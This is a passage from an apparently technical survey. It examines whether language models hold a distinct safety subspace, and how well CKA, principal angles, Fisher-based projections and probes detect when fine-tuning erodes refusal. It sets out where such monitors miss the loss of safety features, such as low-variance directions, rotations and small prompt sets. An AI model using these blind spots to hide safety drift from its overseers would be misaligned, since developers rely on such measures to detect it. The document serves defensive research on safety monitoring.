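Measuring how a safety subspace drifts makes sense only if the subspace has some special connection to safety. If the same directions are also used for mathematics, summarising and everything else a model does, their movement shows that the model changed but not that its safety did. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that no separate safety subspace exists. Most of its evidence concerns weights, while most of the drift measurements described so far concern activations.

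### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix. As in Pan and colleagues' decomposition, the SVD of $\Delta W$ pairs each input pattern $v_i$ with the direction $u_i$ in which that pattern shifts the output. A "subspace of weight updates" often means the span of the leading $u_i$, which leaves out the $v_i$. Suppose safety training adds $u v_1^\top$ and maths training adds $u v_2^\top$, where only harmful requests activate $v_1$ and only equations activate $v_2$. The two updates have the same subspace but affect different prompts. The span also ignores sign, so $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have the same subspace even though one undoes the other.

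A single activation direction can also correspond to many weight directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training signal at a layer's output lies in $r$ dimensions, up to $rd$ directions in a $d \times d$ weight matrix can matter. With $r=1$ and $d=4{,}096$, that is up to 4,096 directions out of 16.8 million. Refusal could therefore depend on one direction in activations and still have no compact subspace in weights.

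### Keeping and removing the supposed safety directions

Ponkshe and colleagues studied three Qwen-2.5 models and two Llama models. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and used the leading singular vectors of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, $U_kU_k^\top\Delta W$. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors from the same difference and singular vectors of a random matrix.

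The candidate subspace contained about the same share of an update's squared size as the control subspaces did, whether the data was useful or harmful. But the part inside the candidate subspace had more effect on behaviour. The table gives the share of fine-tuning's effect that remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept half of all directions. These shares are calculated from their scores, with the two controls averaged.

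| Model | Maths gain: candidate | Maths gain: controls | Added harmfulness: candidate | Added harmfulness: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, and that the directions aren't specific to safety. The table supports the first claim better than the second. In three of the five models, the candidate directions' advantage over the controls was more than twice as large for harmfulness as for maths. This only hints at specificity to safety, because the maths scores are rounded to whole percentage points and the gains were as small as seven points.

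They also removed the candidate directions from updates trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. If harm were confined to those directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than helpfulness. Instead, maths accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Two Qwen models kept steady general knowledge scores and refused no more than about 6% of benign prompts, so neither a loss of general ability nor over-refusal explains the result.

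This is strong evidence against filtering updates with these subspaces, but weaker evidence about small subspaces, because even the lowest setting kept 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a 4,096-dimensional layer. A mechanism that used only one or two of them could go unnoticed.

### An overlap score based on energy

The candidate subspace might simply have been the wrong one, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates with each other. For two matrices, they keep the fewest leading singular vectors that capture a chosen fraction $\eta$ of each matrix's energy. With the vectors as columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the score is

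$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where MSO stands for mode subspace overlap. This is projector overlap extended to subspaces of different sizes, and its random baseline is $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most instead, since one builds safety and the other damages it. The useful and harmful runs shared a starting checkpoint and a training recipe, which could explain some of their similarity. That doesn't explain the result of a second comparison, in which the researchers made their own safety-tuned models and found the most overlap between the safety and maths updates.

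They applied the same score to the activations of 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. But this test is poorly suited to finding a refusal direction. Suppose maths and harmful prompts both vary along the same 50 directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Harmful prompts also lie 5 units further along a 51st direction, where the standard deviation is 1. That direction holds about 0.5% of the harmful prompts' energy, so a subspace that captures 90% of the energy would leave it out, and the overlap between the maths and harmful prompts would be about 0.9. A probe along the 51st direction would still rank a harmful prompt above a maths prompt more than 99.9% of the time.

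The broad conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable therefore goes beyond the evidence and conflicts with the success of linear probes. In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that directions in a particular checkpoint can control refusal. They deny only that these directions form a stable, safety-only subspace that developers can edit without affecting other abilities. Studies of refusal directions rarely test whether such a subspace exists, but defences that protect a fixed weight subspace depend on something close to it.

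### Regions that change with the prompts

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested published methods for finding "safety regions", the weights or neurons that matter most for safe behaviour. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases.

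The regions overlap more than those figures suggest. If 80% of each region is common to all ten and the other 20% is unique to it, the IoU is only 0.29. Li, Su and colleagues found stronger evidence against a separate safety region when they removed the components that the same method selected for ordinary instructions. For a method that finds neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. It can fall only if the removal takes a larger share of the components common to every region than of the rest, so the components that every set of harmful prompts identified were disproportionately ones that ordinary instructions also use.

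*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace, and that one refusal example gives nearly the same subspace as a whole batch. But low rank doesn't imply that the subspace is specific to safety. Refusals tend to open with the same words, and Labunets argued that in OLMo these shared openings push activations towards the same vector. Benign answers that all began with "Sure" might produce gradients in a subspace of equally low rank.

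*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the entanglement finding and tries to create the separation instead. It proposes new coordinates for the weights, meant to keep safety-critical components apart from those that adapt to a task.

### SafeAnchor's subspace across three domains

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, built a defence on the assumption that a safety subspace does exist in weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, law and programming in turn. To find the subspace, they took 500 calibration examples and computed how the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes with a layer's LoRA parameters $\delta$:

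$$F = \frac1N\sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)^\top .$$

This is an empirical Fisher information matrix. Its leading eigenvectors are the parameter changes that most affect the calibration answers, and about eight of them account for 90% of the total in each layer. During training, SafeAnchor removes all or most of each task gradient's component along those eigenvectors. After each domain, it re-estimates the subspace and merges the new basis with the old one.

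Ordinary LoRA lowered a combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias from 91.4 to 43.6, while the full SafeAnchor method kept it at 85.2. In the most relevant test, strict projection without SafeAnchor's other safeguards kept the score at 79.6. This prevented about three quarters of the loss in safety and lost less than a fifth of the improvement on the new domains. The trade-off is much better than Ponkshe and colleagues would predict, but the two studies define their subspaces differently, and SafeAnchor acts throughout training instead of filtering a finished update.

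Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured drift. They divided the geodesic distance by its maximum, so that 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular.

| Comparison | Mean cosine | Normalized Grassmannian distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after medicine | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Before and after law | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Before and after programming | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Start to finish | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Random subspaces | 0.006 | 0.996 |

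A distance of 0.38 corresponds to a typical angle of 34 degrees. The subspace clearly persisted, probably in part because the method steers training away from those directions and penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the calibration prompts. There are no matching figures for the ordinary LoRA run, in which safety collapsed. If that run's subspace also moved by 0.38, the distance would be a poor indicator of safety.

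Merging could also make the drift look smaller. Joining two bases and taking an SVD gives the flag mean of the two subspaces, which lies halfway between them if they have equal dimension and the result keeps that dimension. If the table compares merged subspaces, as the notation suggests, an angle of 22 degrees after the medical stage could mean the new estimate turned by about 43 degrees.

### What a random baseline can't show

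Random subspaces are a weak baseline in any large space, and SafeAnchor's is especially weak because each set of LoRA parameters in the drift analysis has 131,072 coordinates. If gradients from all kinds of text share a few dominant directions, even unrelated subspaces will overlap far more than random ones. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the subspace is specific to safety. The calibration set also includes helpful answers to benign prompts as well as refusals, so some of the eight directions may control answering in general.

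SafeAnchor compares its calibration data with only one alternative, a random subset of training examples, which gives a nearly flat eigenvalue spectrum. This suggests that the calibration gradients are unusually concentrated, but safety may not be the reason, since repetitive answers could have the same effect.

A more informative comparison would use a matched subspace, built by running the same procedure on 500 benign prompts with equally repetitive answers and keeping eight directions with similar eigenvalues. If this subspace largely coincided with the safety subspace, the safety subspace would not be specific to safety. If it were separate but drifted by the same amount, the distance of 0.38 would reflect the fine-tuning recipe. If protecting it preserved refusals just as well, the benefit would come from restraining the most sensitive weights, whatever they do.

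The same gap affects claims about activations. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite Guardian, a model that screens prompts for harm, on benign instructions. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and they report that 77% of the activation change lay in a 32-dimensional safety subspace. But they built that subspace largely from the variation among prompts within each class, using only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct benign ones. Their method can extract at most 57 dimensions from that many prompts, and the safety subspace took up more than half of them. Thirty-two high-variance directions from prompts unrelated to safety, such as cooking questions, might have captured a similar share of the change.

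### Entering a subspace that training at first avoids

Fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first step has no component in the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues define that subspace with the Fisher matrix $F$ of the full weights, computed on the answers a safe model should give. A small change $\Delta\theta$ from the original weights $\theta^*$ lowers the average log-probability of those answers by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$, so the leading eigenvectors of $F$ are the directions in which a change of a given size lowers it most.

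A two-dimensional example shows how training can move along a sensitive direction even when the initial gradient has no component along it. Let $a$ be the position along a harmless task direction and $b$ the position along a sensitive one, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-a+ab$. At the starting point $(0,0)$, the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training at first moves only along $a$. The gradient along $b$ equals $a$, so it becomes nonzero as $a$ grows. By time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-t^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, it is then about $\lambda t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

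For a general gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$, the path begins

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, that $g$ has almost no component along them, and that $(\nabla g)g$ has a component of at least $\gamma$ along them, weighted by $F^{1/2}$. Curvature then moves the weights into the sensitive subspace by a distance proportional to $t^2$. Because the loss is quadratic in that distance, they conclude that the loss grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\gamma^2t^4$.

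The damage they call inevitable follows only if the curvature condition holds, and they don't measure $\gamma$ because doing so takes too much computation. The main proof also assumes that the original model is perfectly safe and that training follows a smooth path down the gradient, although an appendix relaxes the first assumption. More seriously, the lower bound subtracts an error of order $t^3$, which can be larger than the $t^4$ term when $t$ is small, so the fourth-power law needs a further condition to keep the error small. Rotation of the sensitive subspace adds a correction of order $t^2$ to the movement, the same order as the effect itself, so the result also requires $\gamma$ to be large enough to outweigh this correction.

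The experiments test other parts of the theory. The Fisher eigenvalues fell off sharply, although a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The researchers also scored seven fine-tuning datasets by how far the finished update extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It failed for 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they look harmless but damage safety, which is the kind of case the theory is meant to explain. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. It also grows with the size of the update, so comparisons need to control for that size.

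The mechanism is still a good reason not to rely on a single check at the start of training. In the two-dimensional example, removing the gradient's $b$ component only at the start changes nothing, but removing it at every step keeps $b$ at zero. If the sensitive subspace rotates, the projection has to rotate with it. SafeAnchor's safety score fell from 85.2 to 80.1 when it stopped updating the subspace between domains, which is consistent with this.

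### A control matched in dimension and variance

A large subspace distance can be hard to interpret alone. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) started LoRA adapters from sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, then trained them on safety data. Across three models, the adapters' subspaces moved by Grassmann distances of 3.27 to 4.03, or 0.82 to 1.01 with a penalty for leaving the starting subspace. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, the adapter trained without the penalty gave slightly more safe answers (96.8% compared with 95.2%). They don't report how far a similar adapter moves when trained on benign data.

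To claim that a safety subspace drifted or stayed fixed, researchers need to take the same measurement on a non-safety subspace of equal dimension and variance. In activations, they can build one from contrasts between benign topics, such as cooking and geography, using the same layer, token position and number of prompts. The contrasts should account for a similar share of the variance at the reference checkpoint.

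The two classes in each control should also be about as far apart as the harmful and harmless prompts, because a poorly separated control would make the safety subspace look unusually stable by comparison. In the earlier noise example, halving the distance between the averages lowers the expected cosine between independent estimates from 0.61 to 0.28, so the angle grows from 52 to 74 degrees with no change in the model.

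The comparison needs more than one benign subspace as a control, because benign subspaces will differ in how far they move. Suppose the safety subspace turns by 30 degrees during fine-tuning. If only one of 50 matched benign subspaces turns as far, training moved the safety subspace unusually far. If 25 of them do, a 30-degree turn is typical for that fine-tuning run.

The same comparison can test whether a subspace matters for behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced their seven safety-related trait directions with seven unrelated ones, and their monitor missed many more of the dangerous checkpoints. For defences that penalise movement in a refusal subspace, the random-subspace control suggested earlier would be more informative with matched benign subspaces. A subspace can pass this test even if it also supports other abilities, as long as protecting it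 preserves refusals better than protecting the control subspaces does.

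## CKA compared with subspace measures

Principal angles, flag averages and probes all require someone to locate a safety subspace first. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not, because it compares all the activations at a layer. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two checkpoints arrange the same prompts. It needs no labels or choice of $k$, and it works when the two models' activations have different dimensions. However, a safety direction may be such a small part of the activations that losing it does not affect the score.

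### How linear CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised CKA for comparing neural networks. The linear version has four steps:

1. Run the same $n$ prompts through both checkpoints, and store the activations from one layer and token position as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$.
2. Subtract the average row from each matrix.
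3. Compute the $n \times n$ matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each entry is the dot product of two prompts' activations, so it is large when both prompts lie far from the average in a similar direction.
4. Treat the two matrices as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.

The same number can also be computed from the features instead of the prompts:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

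Rotating all the activations does not change the CKA score. If $Y = XQ$ for a rotation matrix $Q$, then $YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, and CKA is 1. This invariance is useful for comparing models with different pretraining seeds, which can hold the same information in different coordinates. Between checkpoints of a short fine-tuning run, the coordinates stay mostly the same, so ignoring rotation discards information that a frozen probe depends on.

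CKA also stays the same if training adds the same vector to every activation or multiplies every activation by the same number. CKA subtracts the average activation, which removes the large shared component that can keep raw cosine similarity high, as may have happened in Chopra's fine-tuned models. But this also removes constant shifts that can ruin a probe's threshold.

The remaining features don't count equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_i$, then $\|X^\top X\|_F^2$ is proportional to $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. A feature with a tenth of another's variance therefore has a hundredth of the other's weight.

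### Two opposite failures

Suppose that a layer has a main feature with variance 1, such as the topic of the prompt, and an uncorrelated safety feature with variance 0.1. Training preserves the main feature and replaces the safety feature with noise of the same variance. With enough prompts to ignore sampling error,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.99 .$$

Judging by the score, almost nothing has changed, but even a refitted probe can no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. CKA is even less sensitive to this loss in a layer with many strong features. In an earlier example, maths and harmful prompts both varied along 50 directions, and a 51st separated them. Replacing the 51st with noise would lower CKA only to 0.9999.

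CKA depends most on the features with the highest variance. If the safety feature had variance 1 and ten other features had variance 0.1 each, replacing the safety feature with noise would lower CKA to 0.09. A prompt set that is half harmful and half harmless produces more variance along the safety direction than ordinary text does, so it makes CKA more sensitive to the loss of the safety feature.

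Suppose instead that training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so that the main feature and the safety feature swap axes. CKA is exactly 1, but the safety direction is at 90 degrees to its old position, and a frozen probe now scores prompts by topic. If topic is unrelated to harm, the frozen probe's AUROC is 0.5, while a refitted probe works as well as before.

CKA can also detect a change that the angle misses. In the toy model from the first section, the harmful prompts split into a fraud group and a weapons group, but the pooled difference-in-means direction didn't turn. If half the prompts are harmless and the rest are divided evenly between fraud and weapons, CKA falls to 0.45. It detects the split without anyone knowing the topics in advance, because it uses the dot products between prompts, and those between fraud and weapons prompts change. In a real layer, other variation would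 dilute this effect.

### SVCCA and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a pair of directions, one in each of two checkpoints' activations, whose projections correlate as strongly as possible across prompts. It then finds further pairs in the same way, requiring their projections to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average correlation across pairs.

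CCA gives low-variance features as much weight as high-variance ones. In the noise example, the correlations are 1 for the main feature and 0 for the lost safety feature, so the score is 0.5. The disadvantage is that CCA gives low-variance noise equal weight too. CCA is also unreliable when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, because it can then usually find perfectly correlated projections in unrelated data.

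SVCCA (singular vector CCA) deals with these problems by first discarding the principal components with the least variance. The result can depend on the cutoff. In the noise example, the main feature accounts for 91% of the variance, so keeping 90% discards the safety feature and gives a score of 1, while keeping 99% retains both features and gives 0.5. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those whose directions account for more of the original activations.

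Procrustes distance is closer to CKA. It rotates one set of activations to match the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_* .$$

This Procrustes distance compares all the activations, whereas the earlier one compared the bases of two subspaces. When $X$ and $Y$ are scaled to norm 1, $d^2$ lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotation. But it weights features by their variance instead of the square of their variance, so it is more sensitive than CKA to low-variance features. In the noise example, $d^2$ is 0.18, or 9% of its maximum, while $1-\text{CKA}$ is 1% of its maximum.

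### CKA as an average over tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give CKA a more practical meaning by relating it to linear readouts, which turn activations into scores as a probe does. Let $z$ assign a target number to each prompt, such as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. At each checkpoint, choose the weights $w$ that maximise

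$$\frac1n z^\top Xw - \frac b2\|w\|^2 ,$$

where the first term rewards scores that match the targets and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are $X^\top z/(nb)$, which give the prompts the scores $XX^\top z/(nb)$. The dot product of the two checkpoints' scores measures their agreement on this task, and it is proportional to

$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z .$$

For random, independent targets with variance 1, the average of this quantity is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of each checkpoint's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly. A high CKA therefore means linear readouts from the two checkpoints agree closely on average over a very wide range of tasks. That is a good reason to use CKA to test whether fine-tuning has changed a model's general representation of its inputs.

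A developer worried about refusal cares about separating harmful from harmless prompts, which is just one of the 599 independent ways to assign centred targets to 600 prompts. Tasks that depend on high-variance features also produce larger scores, so they contribute more to the average. In the noise example, the safety feature accounts for about 1% of the original checkpoint's agreement with itself, so losing it entirely lowers CKA by about 0.01.

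Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixing $z$ may be useful for testing a specific hypothesis. If $z$ is the harmful and harmless labels, agreement falls to zero in the noise example and doesn't change in the rotation example. This single-task version needs labelled prompts, but it would let researchers compare how two models encode harm even if the models don't share coordinates.

They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average distance between optimal readouts, but the reverse isn't generally true. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, though it still doesn't specifically measure safety-relevant differences.

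### Do the scores track behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures against changes in what a model could do. In one experiment, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the measured difference exceeded that between two BERT models with different random seeds. Probe accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

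CKA didn't cross that threshold until 97% of the components had been removed, by which point probe accuracy was 63%. This is the same problem as in the noise example, but in a real network. The threshold depends on how much a measure varies between seeds, so the test doesn't isolate sensitivity, but a monitor that missed a 17-point loss in accuracy would be of little use.

PWCCA detected the deletions sooner but was too sensitive to random seeds. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better on this test, where ignoring rotation helps.

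Ding and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between each score and differences in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger representational differences always came with larger differences in accuracy.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components deleted before detection | 97% | about 85% | about 55% |
| Probe accuracy at that point | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| Correlation: different layers and seeds, sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
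| Correlation: deleted components, sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Correlation: fine-tuning seeds, accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Correlation: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The test with different fine-tuning seeds most closely resembles safety drift. It used 100 models fine-tuned from one BERT checkpoint to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Using only activations on ordinary sentences, all three measures partly tracked this variation, CKA least well.

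None of the measures worked on the numerical test, so comparing whole activations may not show how a model will behave on inputs unlike those used for the comparison. For example, CKA measured on plainly worded requests might not show how a model will respond to jailbreaks.

### Outliers and shifted groups

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the activations can raise or lower the score without changing a network's behavior, according to Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

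To see why, suppose that the activations vary equally along 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, so a typical activation has length 10. At the later checkpoint, 2% of the prompts move 50 units along a new direction, and nothing else changes. That direction now has variance $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 50^2 = 49$, and

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100 + 49^2}} = 0.20 .$$

A probe perpendicular to the new direction gives every prompt the same score as before. The moved prompts might simply share an unusual format.

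Outliers present at both checkpoints have the opposite effect. If the same 2% of prompts were already outliers at the earlier checkpoint, and training replaced the other 100 directions with unrelated noise, CKA would be 0.96. The score is therefore worth recomputing without the prompts whose activations are furthest from the average.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that uses the order of distances instead of their size. Its triplet index takes three prompts at a time, checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third, and reports how often the result is the same in both sets of activations. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.5.

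If 2% of the prompts move, about 94% of triplets contain none of them, so the index can change by at most about 0.06. This largely fixes the problem with outliers but not the one with weak safety features, because high-variance features still determine most of the distances between prompts.

### Too few prompts

With few prompts and many dimensions, standard CKA can be high even when the activations at two checkpoints have nothing in common. CKA compares the matrix $XX^\top$ from each checkpoint. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the activations, so they are positive in both matrices. In high dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are comparatively small and the diagonals make the two matrices similar.

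For two unrelated random matrices with $n$ prompts and $d$ dimensions each, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues give reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

Unrelated activations that vary equally along all 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.98 for 64 prompts, 0.93 for 300 and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. If they varied equally along 100 directions, the baseline for 64 prompts would be about 0.61.

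A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. It averages about zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on brain scans and the activations of image-recognition networks. When they shuffled the brain data so that each scan was paired with the wrong image, standard CKA hardly changed, while the corrected score fell to zero. It is easy to run the same check on checkpoints by shuffling the prompts at one of them.

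More data also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a 2024 study of image models, most versions of CKA stabilized at about ten images for each of 1,000 categories, and the researchers used 10,000 images for linear CKA. The safety studies below used 64 and 300 prompts.

### Guard models after benign fine-tuning

Hossain and colleagues make the strongest claim for CKA as a safety measure. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian and two other guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples, then compared each model's final-layer activations before and after fine-tuning. The Fisher score in the table is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the sum of the spreads within the two classes.

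| Model | Refusals | CKA with original | Fisher score | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% → 15% | 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.83 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

The researchers conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than the distance activations move. Their main evidence comes from Granite Guardian. When they added a penalty on movement in the safety subspace, the activations still moved 63% as far within that subspace as without it. But CKA was 0.98, and the model refused 75% of harmful prompts.

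The other two models don't fit this conclusion well. Both had a CKA of 0.83, but refusals rose in LlamaGuard and fell in WildGuard. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly even though the model stopped refusing. The distance between its class averages fell by 28%, so the spread within the classes must have shrunk by a little more. In a separate evaluation of WildGuard, the penalty lowered ASR from 17.1% to 3.6%, while in the main results it raised CKA from 0.83 to 0.86.

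The behavioural figures are also imprecise. The test used only 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's increase amounts to two replies. The researchers identified refusals by keyword, which suits guard models poorly because they are built to classify prompts. 90% of the original LlamaGuard's replies counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

The CKA figures come from 64 samples of the same small prompt set that defined the safety subspace, in which some prompts appear more than once. With so few prompts, a CKA of 0.83 is hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline, and the study doesn't report one.

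Granite Guardian's CKA, Fisher score, distance between averages and cosine similarity with the original are all exactly 0.00, although its activations moved by 48.64 units within the safety subspace. These zeros are also suspicious because even badly scrambled activations would normally give a standard CKA above zero with only 64 samples. Exact zeros could occur if the model produced the same activation for every prompt or if the calculation returned invalid numbers. None of its replies refused or complied, so the model may have broken as a whole, rather than losing only its safety geometry.

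### Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones

CKA can be more informative when researchers compute it separately for two kinds of prompt. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless examples of maths, code and general reasoning. After fine-tuning, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

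At each layer, they calculated how much the activations had changed on the harmful requests, relative to 300 harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means training changed the arrangement of both sets equally. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23, where CKA was 0.819 on harmful requests and 0.920 on harmless ones. In the 7B model, it peaked at 1.50 in layer 17. Like the matched benign subspaces suggested earlier, the harmless prompts control for the general effects of fine-tuning.

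The ratio is unreliable where both distances are small. In layer 6 of the 3B model it was 2.21, almost as high as the peak, although the two CKA values were 0.976 and 0.989. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high ratios in early layers to noise. That may be right, but then anyone using the ratio also has to judge how much absolute change is enough to make it reliable.

The choice of prompts can also raise the ratio. The study uses standard CKA, which has an upward bias that is larger for prompts whose activations vary along more directions. Suppose training completely destroyed the arrangement of both sets of activations, and the harmful ones varied equally along 50 directions and the harmless ones equally along 300. With 300 prompts in each set, the CKA distances would be about 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmless ones. The ratio would be 1.7, even though training had affected both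 arrangements equally. Corrected CKA would avoid this.

Zhu and colleagues also refitted two probes at each checkpoint. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and its accuracy stayed at about 98% in both models. The low CKA on harmful requests therefore didn't mean that information about harm had disappeared.

The other probe predicted whether the model would refuse or fulfil a harmful request. After fine-tuning, it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers call this a collapse, but the original probe had little room to improve on guessing because the original 3B model refused 91% of the requests. That probe first beat the 91% baseline at layer 18, with 92.3% accuracy. AUROC would have been a better measure because refusals far outnumbered fulfilled requests.

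They then used the ratio to decide where to apply a penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty discourages movement along a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies, much as ProCon does.

| Model | Layers with the penalty | CKA ratio in those layers | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | – | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 1.88 to 1.93 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 1.45 to 2.27 | 18.7% |
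| 3B | 19–32 | 1.09 to 2.27 | 10.0% |
| 7B | None | – | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 1.25 to 1.50 | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 0.74 to 1.50 | 19.3% |

The 7B results support using the ratio to choose layers, because extending the penalty into layers where the representations of harmless prompts had changed more made the model less safe. The 3B results are less clear, since penalising the layers around the peak barely helped, and the researchers chose the wider range after seeing this result. Penalising only two layers led to fewer harmful answers than penalising seven, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 69% in the original model to 46%. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen layers, over several seeds, would show how much the ratio contributes.

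The same training didn't make Qwen2.5-14B less safe. Comparing its ratios with those of the smaller models would test whether a high ratio indicates danger or is common after this kind of fine-tuning.

### Which question each measure answers

CKA, principal angles, refitted probes and ablation often disagree because they measure different things. The table applies when researchers use the same prompts at both checkpoints.

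| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Do the two checkpoints arrange these prompts in the same way overall? | Activations from both checkpoints, with no labels | The loss of a low-variance safety feature; any rotation |
| Principal angles | Does the safety subspace contain the same directions? | A subspace from each checkpoint, in shared coordinates | Weaker activation; a constant shift; a change in how later layers use the subspace |
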